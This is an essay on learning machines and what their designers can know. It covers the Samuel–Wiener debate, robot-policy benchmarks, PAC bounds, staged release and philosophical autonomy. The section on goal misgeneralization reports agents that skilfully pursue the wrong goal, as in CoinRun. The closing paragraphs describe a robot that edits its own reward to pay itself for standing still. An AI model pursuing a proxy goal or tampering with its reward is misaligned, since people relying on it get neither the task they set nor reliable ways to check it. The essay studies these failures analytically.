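By 1960 there was a real learning machine, a program for playing draughts (checkers) written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that the program could learn to play a better game than Samuel himself after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of features that might matter, which he described as redundant and incomplete. He did not specify how much each feature counted or whether it was good or bad.

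The program scored a position *s* with a sum of the form

V(*s*) = Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ(*s*),

where each fᵢ measures a feature and learning adjusts the weights wᵢ. Take just two features, the program's lead in pieces and its lead in available moves, with made-up values. One option leaves it a piece ahead but two moves behind. The other leaves the pieces level and puts it three moves ahead. If pieces have a weight of 4 and moves a weight of 1, the options score 4 − 2 = 2 and 3, so it chooses the second. If play raises the weight of pieces to 6, they score 4 and 3, and it chooses the first. Samuel knew the formula and the features from the start. He didn't know the weights until the program had found them, but he could then read them.

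The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw draughts programs as evidence of danger. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacks the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He reports that the programs needed 10 to 20 hours to beat their programmer, and concludes that they escape from "the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He also credits them with originality, both in their tactics and in the weights they arrive at.

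Losing at draughts is a weak reason to say that somebody has lost control. Samuel could switch off the program, change its features or go back to its old weights, however badly he played. Wiener's better argument is about time. He allows that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but they may understand it only after it has finished, when their criticism no longer helps. Somebody with a working off switch may therefore not know when to use it. Wiener compares a person in charge of such a machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because he cannot sense his body's position.

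Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of his answer, in which he says that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argues that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what has been put into a machine comes out of it, and that its apparent intentions are those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel says that to believe anything else is to believe in magic or to think that human will is an illusion.

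Samuel's reply is consistent with the fact that his own program outplayed him, because the reply concerns whose purposes the program serves, not how well it plays. He had told it to win at draughts, and it had no other goal. His phrase about subsidiary intentions even allows for plans he had never thought of, provided that they serve the goal he set.

For the same reason, Samuel's reply misses Wiener's main point. In Wiener's example, a program maximises production at a bottle factory, and the owner may be bankrupt, with a stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The factory has no will of its own, and its goal came from a human. The harm comes from what the owner did not foresee and did not notice in time. Wiener therefore warns us to be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Samuel could have accepted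 this warning without retracting anything he said about intentions.

Wiener and Samuel disagree about whether the learned weights are original. Wiener calls them original because the programmer did not know them. Samuel would presumably say that they follow from rules he wrote, so they are his in the way that the answer to a sum belongs to whoever set it. Wiener judges originality by who knew the weights, while Samuel would judge it by where they came from. Turing's reply to Lovelace made a similar shift, since she had said that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything and he answered that machines often surprised him.

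Samuel had not changed his mind when he commented on an earlier paper of Wiener's. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and pointed to the good that computers had done. That record counts against a general forecast of disaster, but it has little bearing on whether an owner can understand a fast machine in time to stop it.

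### Knowing the procedure without knowing the product

A programmer may know what she put into a machine without knowing what will come out, even if Samuel is right that nothing comes out that has not gone in. For example, one arithmetic procedure starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps, but starting from 27, it takes 111 and climbs to 9,232 on the way. Although the procedure is simple, mathematicians have spent decades trying to prove that every starting number reaches 1.

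A learning procedure has the same property, with more to keep track of. It can be written as

θ_final = A(θ₀, D, *z*),

where A is the learning algorithm, θ₀ the starting numbers, D the data and *z* any random choices made along the way. The designer may have written every line of A. To find out θ_final, she generally has to carry out the training.

When a machine learns from its own practice, its designers can't read the data beforehand. A draughts program's current weights determine its moves, and the resulting game changes the weights. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. Looking at each game for one minute would take more than 80 years.

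If the designer has saved D and *z*, she can rerun the training and get the same θ, at least in principle. She can't do this in advance for a machine that learns in operation, because part of D does not exist yet. A faster computer would have helped Cully and colleagues find the elbow gait sooner, but it would not have let Matthias's designers foresee what their vehicle would encounter on Mars.

Turing explains that learning changes only a machine's less ambitious rules, which hold for a time. The rules that describe how the machine reacts whatever happens to it stay the same, so a learning machine isn't the contradiction that some of his readers might have thought it was. He suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In the notation above, A stays the same while θ changes. A designer can know A exactly without knowing what θ will become, just as a lawyer can know exactly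 how Congress passes a bill without knowing next year's laws.

Turing also notes that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed their number. The owner's 200 pass-or-fail marks for the table-clearing robot therefore carry no more information than about 25 characters of plain text on a computer. Anything else in the policy's parameters, which may number in the millions, came from the starting network, the algorithm and the robot's experience of her kitchen. A defender of Samuel can correctly reply that programmers wrote the rule that determined how the kitchen affected the policy, but they could have written it without knowing what the kitchen looks like.

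### When a surprise changes somebody's mind

In his reply to Lovelace, Turing treats a surprise as something he failed to expect. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, thinks this reply is too quick. People have limited memories, so they can't help being surprised all the time in this everyday sense, and such surprises show very little. She is interested in surprises that make people reconsider how they understand themselves, the world or their place in it.

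Delacroix quotes a similar distinction from research on machine learning. Shannon surprise measures how unexpected a piece of data is under a given model, and Bayesian surprise measures how much the data changes beliefs about the model. For an event of probability *p*, the Shannon surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. Any particular sequence of 14 tosses of a fair coin has a Shannon surprise of 14 bits, but someone who knows the coin is fair learns nothing about the coin from the sequence.

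A famous move in the board game Go had nearly the same Shannon surprise but a very different effect. In March 2016, AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it made a move that professional commentators at first thought might be a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose this move about one time in 10,000, which gives 13.3 bits. AlphaGo won the game. Lee said afterwards that he had thought of the program as a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move had changed his mind and seemed to him creative.

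Move 37 was an unforeseen act by a program more skilled than its designers, and for part of the game it was also an unverified result. The developers could look up how unusual the move was, but that didn't explain why it worked.

The elbow gait changed what some engineers thought their own measure meant, which is a modest surprise by Delacroix's standard. She believes computers could surprise people in the deeper sense, and would like them to. She defends only part of what Lovelace meant. She thinks it is wrong to say that true autonomy must start independently of earlier norms, since people also build their norms from inherited ones. Whether a surprising machine is autonomous in any philosophical sense is a separate question. Delacroix also warns that habit and certainty can stop people from being surprised. An engineer who is sure that her robot behaves sensibly may dismiss a strange movement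 as sensor noise and learn nothing from it.

### Can people catch up?

Wiener expected understanding to come late, possibly not "within any given number of years or generations". AlphaZero is a test of this, because it plays chess far better than any human and nobody wrote down what it learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract some of that knowledge and teach it to people.

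The researchers started from positions in which AlphaZero had compared several lines of play. Let z⁺ be the network's internal activity for the line it chose and z⁻ its activity for a line it rejected. They looked for a list of numbers *v*, most of them zero, for which *v*·z⁺ was larger than *v*·z⁻ across a set of examples. Such a *v* is a candidate concept, meaning something more present in the lines AlphaZero chose than in those it rejected.

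Many candidate concepts would be useless or already familiar to chess players. To filter out the useless ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. They filtered out familiar concepts by comparing the network's activity in human games with its activity in AlphaZero's own games, and kept those that AlphaZero's games captured better.

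Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-stage trial. They first solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts without help, then studied further puzzles along with the moves AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this type of puzzle. Schut and colleagues also kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, so we can learn little from the result about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge cannot be taught.

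It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned to state a rule. They learned from examples, as AlphaZero's student had, and a player can find the right move more often without being able to explain it. If that happened here, the study taught them some of AlphaZero's skill but left part of its rule unstated. The study is still evidence that people can discover things they didn't know about a learned policy. It also supports Wiener's point about timing. DeepMind presented AlphaZero in 2017, and Schut and colleagues first circulated their results six years later, in 2023, a delay that is harmless in chess. By then the program had long finished the games that people were still trying to understand.

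In some of the other senses, designers can catch up much sooner. Engineers can discover the elbow gait by watching a recording of the simulation, and a Mars vehicle can send its stored images home. A machine's advantage in skill may last indefinitely. People don't expect to match a calculator at arithmetic, and this causes no trouble as long as they have another way to tell whether its answers are right.

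### Results that nobody has checked

A designer who understands none of her program's moves in chess or draughts can still count its wins, which is how Samuel could know that his draughts program had overtaken him. Mathematics has no such score, and a long argument may look convincing but contain a mistake.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that it was releasing 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the company says that results without such a formal proof could contain errors. OpenAI knows how it trained the model and can read every line of those results, but it still can't say whether their conclusions are true.

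This ignorance need not be permanent, since mathematicians can referee the manuscripts or translate them into Lean. The obstacle for now is mostly labour. One person spending two weeks on each of the 722 manuscripts would need almost 28 years. If a model produces results faster than people can check them, the number of unverified results will grow, even if people could check any one of them.

Formal checking separates knowing that a result is correct from understanding why, a distinction that Samuel and Wiener did not make. A mathematician can be certain that a proof is valid without following the idea behind it, just as Samuel could be certain that he had lost. But Lean verifies only the formal statement it is given. If that statement omits a condition or defines a term too loosely, Lean may accept a valid proof of something other than the intended claim. A person still has to compare the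 statement with what the manuscript claims, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

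## How much can designers find out before a learning robot is put to work?

Marino and Tamburrini (2006) argue in *Learning robots and human responsibility* that the makers of a robot that learns from experience may be unable to write a user manual that guarantees how it will behave under normal operating conditions. The obstacle is the problem of induction, the difficulty of saying what justifies a conclusion about cases nobody has observed.

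After training, engineers usually try a policy on a test set of examples they kept out of the training data. If it does about as well there as it did in training, they expect it to do well in general. Marino and Tamburrini object that this depends on the assumption that the examples represent the situations the robot will meet. They consider this assumption as hard to justify as the conclusions scientists draw from experiments. More tests of the same kind would not help, since they would have the same gaps.

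One may reply that engineers also rely on induction when they certify a bridge, so learning robots are not unusual in this respect. The argument rules out certainty, but it does not settle how strong the evidence can be or what exactly it is evidence for.

### A guarantee for learners, and its conditions

The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning provides a kind of guarantee. A learner receives random, correctly labelled examples and picks a rule from a set of candidates, H. The rule is "approximately correct" if it errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. "Probably" means that the learner must find such a rule with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

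Suppose that H is finite and the learner picks a candidate that fits all *m* of its examples. A bad candidate, one with an error rate above ε, fits any one random example with a probability below 1 − ε. It fits all *m* with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits everything is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

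m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For example, the table-clearing robot might tell fragile objects from sturdy ones by a rule with 100 on-off settings, so that |H| = 2¹⁰⁰. With ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is (69.3 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 7,400 labelled objects. This is few for choosing among more than 10³⁰ candidate rules, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of their number. Reducing δ to 0.0001 adds just 460 examples, while reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies the total by ten.

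The bound is much less useful for neural networks. A small network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so the formula gives 2.2 billion examples. Networks often do well with far fewer, because the number the bound gives is sufficient but not necessary. The bound also holds only under certain conditions, and a household robot violates several of them.

| Condition | Does a household robot meet it? |
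|---|---|
| The examples are independent | No. Successive camera images are nearly identical, and each movement affects the next image |
| Later cases come from the same source as the examples | Not in a home that differs from the training kitchens |
| Every label is correct | Often not, since demonstrators make mistakes |
| One of the candidates is the right rule | Nobody can check |
| The learner finds a candidate that fits every example | Sometimes |
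| The rule stays the same after training | Only if its makers freeze it |

Marino and Tamburrini make the points about labels and the right rule, and ask how anyone could identify the correct rule for recognising a tiger in a picture. Some versions of the bound allow for wrong labels and imperfect candidate rules, but they require more examples. The condition that later cases resemble the examples is harder to drop.

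Even if a robot met every condition, the bound would limit only how often it errs. Marino and Tamburrini point out that the few remaining errors could be disastrous. For example, the 1% of objects that the table-clearing robot misjudges might include all the crystal.

One of their examples needs correcting. They state that rules made of two conjunctions joined by "or" are not PAC-learnable. Such a rule might be "leave the object alone if it is tall and silver, or if it is lit and waxy". The result they cite, which Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant published in 1988, is narrower. Learning these rules is hard only if the learner has to give its answer in the same form. Even that depends on the assumption that the problems computer scientists call NP-complete have no fast randomised solution, which most of them believe but nobody has proved. A learner that may use another form can multiply the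 rule out:

(tall and silver) or (lit and waxy) = (tall or lit) and (tall or waxy) and (silver or lit) and (silver or waxy).

It starts with every possible "or" clause and deletes any clause that is false of an object the robot should leave alone. With 20 features and their opposites, there are only 820 clauses of one or two terms to check. The drawback is that this wider set of rules contains more candidates, which raises the bound from 4,900 examples for the original form to about 57,000 when ε = δ = 0.01. The correction removes one reason to doubt that designers can certify a learning robot, but it doesn't affect the more serious doubts about the conditions.

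### What a clean test record shows

Testing a finished policy requires fewer assumptions than the bound, because it doesn't matter how the policy was produced. Suppose the makers freeze the table-clearing robot's policy and run 3,000 independent trials in the conditions it will work in, without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. At *p* = 0.1% this is just under 5%, so the makers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, *n* trials without failure rule out rates above roughly 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

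A robot with a failure rate of 0.1% would still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, the makers would need about three million trials without a failure. At 30 seconds each, these would take one robot almost three years of nonstop running.

Matthias remarks in a footnote that a statistical fact is no guarantee. This is true of any single occasion, but it also applies to a scripted welding arm, whose makers know only from statistics how fast its motors wear out. People accept such figures for car brakes and medicines, and a manufacturer can use them to decide whether a robot is ready to sell. They are weaker evidence for a learned policy, mainly because its makers can seldom use rules to predict what it will do in untested cases, so the trials have to resemble later use.

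Robotics researchers can rarely run thousands of trials. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, gave each policy 25 trials per task on physical robots. One policy, π0.5, put a mug on a coaster in all 25 trials. A policy that fails 11% of the time would get a perfect score in about 5% of such tests, so this result does not rule out a failure rate that high.

Choosing the best of several versions makes small tests even less reliable. If 20 versions of a policy all succeed 80% of the time and engineers test each one 25 times, there is an 87% chance that at least one version succeeds in 23 or more trials. The engineers might then release that version as one that works 92% of the time. This is a form of overfitting, in which a rule suits the examples at hand better than the task. Marino and Tamburrini warn that overfitting can occur with test data as well as training data. The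 remedy is to test the chosen version again in new trials.

### What happens when conditions change

Until recently, many researchers tested robot policies on tasks almost identical to the training tasks. One example is LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks differ from its training tasks only in the starting positions of objects, and by too little for a person to see. They took three models that succeed more than 90% of the time on the original tasks and varied the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings, giving each model 50 attempts per task.

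Moving the objects or altering the tasks reduced success to nearly zero. The abstract gives the figure as 0.0%, but π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks after the objects had moved. When the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed on air. It made almost the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

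In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on the same simulated tasks under seven kinds of change. The results for two of the models show that some changes matter more than others.

| What changed | π0, success rate | OpenVLA-OFT, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Position, distance or angle of the outside camera | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 6.6% | 37.2% |
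| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Positions of objects, or extra objects | 70.4% | 77.1% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but some were not. For example, the camera could move to twice its usual distance from the scene. Still, a person who had learned to put a bottle in a basket would have little trouble doing it with her elbow starting at a different angle.

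They also applied changes in pairs. The model they tested succeeded less often than it would have if the two effects had been independent, so engineers can't safely rely on testing each change by itself. A kitchen with 20 features that each come in two versions has over a million possible combinations.

More varied training helped. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under changed conditions. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Designers can evidently prepare a policy for some changes they anticipate, though not all equally well.

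Newer models lose much less on these tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own model scored 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% on Fei and colleagues' changed versions, where π0.5 was only 2.1 points behind. By then the benchmark had been public for a year, so developers could prepare for these particular changes.

Other recent tests still find large drops. *X2Real* (2026) compares four policies in simulation. All did worse in unfamiliar settings, and one fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. In *HAF-VLA* (2026), moving a table by 30 centimetres cut π0.5's average score on a humanoid robot's task from 70% to 40%, while the researchers' own system fell from about 87% to 73%. A sensor fault can be worse than a change in the room. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), π0.5 succeeded only 2% of the time in simulation when researchers covered the camera on the robot's wrist, and 20% when they covered the other camera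 instead.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simulation predicts a policy's performance on a physical robot. One policy was run on five tasks under seven conditions, both in simulation and on a physical arm, with 20 physical trials for each combination of task and condition. The simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the physical ones (R² = 0.49) and tended to be too high. On the fitted line, a 50% success rate on the physical arm corresponds to 58% in simulation. The simulator was better at predicting how much of its normal success the policy would keep when conditions changed, with an average error of 12.3 percentage points.

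Their simulated tests also show why success under familiar conditions is a poor basis for choosing a policy. A small model called ACT did better than π0.5 on the unchanged single-arm tasks, succeeding 29.2% of the time compared with 21.2%. But changes in appearance reduced ACT's success rate by about 29% on average, and π0.5's by only about 8%.

Some policies perform fairly well on physical robots when conditions change. The model in *WLA³* (2026) averaged 81.9% over six tasks with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds, and π0.5 averaged about 66%. These averages cover only changed conditions, so they don't show how much the changes lowered the scores.

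The same policies usually fail at harder tasks, even under controlled conditions. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fixed the lighting, cameras and starting layout for 18 physical tasks. The best policy, again π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of trials. Experts who controlled the same kinds of robot by hand succeeded every time, so the machinery was capable of the tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to testing what a buyer would want to know. In one part of their study, operators made up tasks on the spot at 124 real sites such as homes, offices and factories. The five robot policies and three general AI models that controlled the robots had no practice at these tasks, and none succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category.

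In another part, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations for each of several fixed tasks, where they would later test the robot, and retrained the five robot policies on them. π0.5 then succeeded 84% of the time on one type of arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. The two parts used different tasks, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of the demonstrations. But the results show that a manufacturer could truthfully advertise a robot that works nine times out of ten, and its buyers could still find that it fails at most of what they ask. A policy's rank in one part was also a poor predictor of its rank in the other.

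An AI agent can also write a control program for each task and revise it when something goes wrong, without using a learned robot policy. The agents in *OpenRUA* (2026) failed at most tasks, but they did no worse on unfamiliar ones (28.1% success) than on familiar ones (26.3%).

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In most of these tests the robot gets worse at its job. A robot may also stay competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, a more troubling failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin.

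During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training as going to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from ordinary failure by comparing two explanations of the path τ that a program takes. The path has probability p_agt(τ) if the program is pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) if it is following an arbitrary policy with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the program earns little of the intended reward but p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. This definition depends only on which explanation fits the behaviour better, so it does not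 require the program to want anything.

Neither the learning bound nor a clean test record would have revealed the problem, because "go to the coin" and "go right" fit every training level equally well. The program would also have passed 3,000 further tests with the coin at the end. The table-clearing robot could learn a similar lesson if the dishwasher stood to the left of the table in every training kitchen. In a kitchen with an oven on the left, it might carefully carry the plates to the oven.

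Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the program go for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that a program trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained a program to find cheese in a maze, but it needed more variety. It kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.

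The researchers could find all these remedies easily because they knew which two things went together in training. In a kitchen, the dishwasher might also be the only white object, the lowest door or the machine nearest the sink, and the designers would have to think of each possibility before they could vary it.

The program in *CoinRun* (2023) instead kept learning in the changed levels, without any reward there, and its developers report that it then pursued the coin. That approach may suit designers who can't list every coincidence in their data, but the machine must keep learning after they have tested it.

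It isn't obvious whether the arm that closed on air had the wrong goal or no goal. Designers could test this before release by placing a box in the arm's way. If the arm was only replaying a memorised movement, it would presumably hit the box. If it went around the box to reach the empty spot, "get to that spot" would better describe what it had learned. Knowing the result would make it easier to choose a repair, since more grasping practice wouldn't help a robot that grasps well in the wrong place.

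### Proofs, limits and small first releases

Designers can avoid some of the uncertainty of testing through formal verification, which means proving that a program has a certain property for every input in a given range. Suppose that the last step of a network sets the grip force, in newtons, to

F = max(0, 3*w* − 2*g*),

where *w* is a weight score between 1 and 2 and *g* is a fragility score between 0 and 1. The largest possible value is 3 × 2 − 2 × 0 = 6, so the force never exceeds 6 newtons. This covers infinitely many inputs and takes no trials at all.

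For a bigger network, a computer can carry such ranges from layer to layer. The ranges tend to widen on the way, so the computer may fail to prove something that is true. An exact method may have to consider each combination of active and inactive units, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Engineers also have to express the property in numbers. They can do so for a limit on grip force, but they have no formula for which camera images contain a guest's hand. The proof also assumes that *w* stays between 1 and 2. If an unusually heavy casserole dish gets a score of 5, the proof no longer applies, and engineers must again rely on induction to judge whether such dishes will turn up.

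A run-time limit is often easier to verify than the policy itself. An engineer can put a few lines of code between the policy and the motor to cap any requested force at 6 newtons, and she can prove that the code works without knowing anything about θ. Some built-in limits lack this advantage, such as the safety network in Hilleli and El-Yaniv's racing game, which was itself learned.

Makers can test what they can't prove by releasing the robot in stages. Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, describe driverless cars moving from simulation to controlled field tests and then to further adjustment on public roads. They propose that makers allow a learning machine into uncontrolled conditions only if its failure rate in controlled tests is markedly lower than an average person's. If people break one glass in 1,000, makers would need about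 3,000 trials without a breakage just to show that the robot is no worse. The rule is also weaker than it looks, because controlled tests can be much easier than real homes and roads.

A small first release provides evidence from real homes while limiting the damage. Suppose ten households each use the robot to carry 30 dishes a day for a month. If nothing breaks in those 9,000 trips, the failure rate is probably below one in 3,000. The makers should then expect at most about 30 breakages in a second month with 100 households.

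But this treats all 9,000 uses as independent, although each kitchen accounted for 900 of them, with the same dishes. For failures that depend on the kitchen, the makers have only ten trials. Even if all ten homes are trouble-free, up to a quarter of all homes could still have trouble, at 95% confidence. To bring that down to 3%, the makers would need about 100 trouble-free homes. Testing in more places therefore matters more than testing for more hours, which counts in favour of Nguyen and colleagues' 124 sites.

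Vallor and Bekey raise an ethical objection to the last stage of testing. Tesla's customers chose to use its automated driving feature while the company was still refining it, but the pedestrians around them had not agreed to be part of the test. Testing a robot in a home raises a milder form of the same problem, because dinner guests have not agreed to it either.

### How learning in operation makes tests expire

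All of this evidence concerns one particular policy. If the robot learns in operation, θ changes, and the 3,000 clean trials came from a policy that the robot no longer uses. A small update may leave nearly all of its behaviour unchanged, but the designers can't assume this without checking. If each robot in a fleet learns at home, the designers soon have a different policy to test for each one.

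Repeating a test of 3,000 trials at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours, so a robot that updated itself every night would need a new test before it had finished the old one. Its makers could run the trials side by side in simulation, but the simulator may predict physical success only roughly. They could also retrain in batches and release a tested version a few times a year. The robot would then adapt more slowly, and a family with unusual crystal might wait months for an improvement.

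Even if the policy is frozen, test results can become outdated because the household can change. A family may buy new glasses, move the table or have a baby who crawls under it. The 6-newton limit would still hold after any of these changes and after every update to θ, but the makers would have to test whether 6 newtons is gentle enough for the new glasses.

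## Does weaker supervision make a robot autonomous in the philosophical sense?

Reducing human control over what a robot learns makes the robot self-governing only if it gains the control that humans lose. When a robot retrains itself overnight and handles the crystal differently the next morning, neither its makers nor the family chose the new grip, but it doesn't follow that the robot chose it. Humphrys's ranking encourages that inference because machines move up it as people have less design work to do.

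### Control that nobody has

When people give up control of a result, nothing else necessarily gains it. In an honest casino, for example, nobody controls or can predict which of a roulette wheel's 37 pockets the ball will land in, but the wheel doesn't control the ball either. Freedom from human control is therefore not enough for self-government.

Michael Wheeler's chapter *Autonomy*, written for a handbook on the ethics of AI, gives the example of tennis players who toss a coin to decide who serves first. The players deliberately give up control of the outcome, and Wheeler sees this as a kind of autonomy, because it can be rational to leave a choice to chance. The toss doesn't make the coin autonomous. Similarly, an engineer who starts training from random parameters exercises this kind of autonomy, but the parameters don't gain any.

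Unlike the wheel, the table-clearing robot has some control, because it tightens its grip if a glass slips. Wheeler, following Dennett, notes that control doesn't require power over every force at work. A footballer can't control the wind, but he still controls a free kick if he allows for the wind. Learning can give a robot more control of this kind, and the robot would have it even if engineers could predict every movement.

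In *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, Pianca and Santucci (2022) nevertheless include unpredictability among the marks of an autonomous robot, though they call it an ambivalent feature. Their own example of simulated robots counts against this. The robots behave in complex and unpredictable ways without any learning, because of how their bodies interact with their surroundings. Autonomous people can also be easy to predict. Anyone who knew the mercenary turned peace activist could tell that he would refuse his next contract, but the refusal would still be his own, because it follows from values he worked out for himself. The dispute between Lovelace and Turing over whether machines can surprise us therefore doesn't settle whether machines govern themselves.

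### Choosing means and choosing ends

Köhler explains weak autonomy with the example of a dog. A man called Jackson orders it to destroy his neighbour's expensive furniture and then merely supervises. The dog decides how best to tear into the furniture without Jackson's control, but it did not choose the task. Jackson, who is strongly autonomous, assigned it and uses the dog as an instrument.

Suppose Jackson had trained the dog less strictly, letting it practise on old sofas and rewarding it when one fell apart, instead of teaching it where to bite. The dog might have found methods he had never thought of. It would have had more choice of means, but the end would still have been Jackson's. Similarly, replacing demonstrations with a reward function gives a robot more choice of means but not of ends.

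Köhler contrasts the dog with Jones, whom Smith hires to service his car. Jones also gets his task from somebody else, so receiving a task is compatible with strong autonomy. Jones can ask whether the job is worth doing, turn it down, or give it up to become a gardener. (Köhler uses the contrast to decide who answers for harm, which is a separate question.)

The dog is a slightly awkward example because dogs have ends that no owner gave them. This one might abandon an armchair to chase a cat. It can therefore take up and give up ends to some extent, though it presumably can't assess whether they are worth pursuing. The table-clearing robot has no ends of its own, so it may have less autonomy than the dog, which Köhler uses to show how little autonomy machines have.

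Wheeler makes a similar distinction but sets a higher standard for full autonomy. An AI system is autonomous in his milder sense if people hand over significant control to it in some area, as they do with self-driving cars. A fully autonomous agent must be able to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience and evidence. Supervising a machine less can therefore make it autonomous in the milder sense, which depends largely on what people do, but it isn't enough to give the machine the abilities that full autonomy requires.

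Wheeler starts from Boden's view that autonomy has three dimensions: how far a creature generates its own mechanisms, how far its past experience has shaped them, and how far it can reflect on them and change them. Learning in operation clearly increases the influence of past experience. But Wheeler argues that even all three dimensions together don't adequately account for a life-plan. For example, a robot could examine and improve the way it plans routes to the dishwasher without ever considering why the table should be clear.

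Haselager's 2005 paper *Robotics, Philosophy and the Problems of Autonomy* goes beyond the contrast between engineers' and philosophers' uses of "autonomy" and asks what makes a goal the machine's own. He suggests that goals belong to a system through its body and its continual effort to keep that body stable. An animal's search for food is its own in this sense because it dies without food. A robot that drives to its charger when the battery falls to 20% does something similar, but if it arrives too late, somebody can plug it in and it carries on as before.

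On this account, an agent can have a goal of its own without having chosen it. People don't choose to be hungry, but their hunger is as much their own as anything they do choose. A robot with a fragile, self-maintaining body might have goals of its own in Haselager's sense and still be unable to assess them or give them up.

### Can a learning method supply new ends?

In most learning methods, training changes how well the policy serves the training objective, but not the objective itself. The same is true when a robot keeps learning in operation, because this only continues the training. The closest thing to an exception is evolution without a written measure of fitness, but the environment then determines which goals persist, and the robot has no more control over its goals than under other methods.

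Wheeler considers a way in which a machine might acquire new values gradually. He cites Niker and colleagues, who argue that the brain revises its values by Bayesian inference, a rule for updating probabilities as evidence comes in. Engineers have used such inference in AI for a long time. Suppose that the table-clearing robot is 50% sure that its owner wants half-full glasses cleared away. She takes one back from the gripper. If she would do this 10% of the time when she wanted them cleared and 60% of the time when she didn't, the new probability is

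0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

The robot now leaves half-full glasses on the table because it has learned something about its owner. Its underlying goal is still to do what she wants, although an observer might say that it has given up a goal. To revise the underlying goal through learning as well, it would need evidence about whether her wishes are worth following. An engineer would have to specify what counts as such evidence, and that specification would be a further standard that the robot does not evaluate.

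Engineers could also let the robot edit its own reward function. Suppose it earns 1 point for each dish it carries, carries 30 dishes a day, and considers switching to a reward for polishing the candlestick. If it judges the change by its current reward, it could lose up to 30 points a day by switching, so it doesn't switch. Pianca and Santucci cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the view that intelligent machines will never change their final goals, because doing so would be counterproductive. If the robot instead judges each change by the new reward, its best choice is to award itself a million points for standing still. The robot doesn't assess whether clearing tables is worthwhile in either case.

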